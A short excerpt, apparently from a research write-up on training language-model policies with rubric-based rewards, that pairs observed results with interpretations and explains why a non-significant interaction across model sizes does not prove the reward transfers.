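|---|---|
| The control improves the policy as much as the rubric does | The gain does not depend on the rubric's information |
| The weak judge works at 7B but not at 32B, while the strong judge works at both | Larger policies need a more accurate judge |
| The 32B policy does worse at equal steps but not at equal KL divergence | The training schedule does not suit the larger policy |
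| The reference reward rises, but judges without the rubric prefer the untrained policy | The rubric leaves out something important or combines its criteria badly |
| The rubric fails at every size in one family | The reward depends on the starting model |

An interaction that is not statistically significant does not by itself show that the reward carries over. If the benefit at 7B was 8 points and the estimated interaction is −2 points, with an interval from −9 to +5, the rubric could have lost all its benefit at 32B. More seeds would be needed to narrow the interval.
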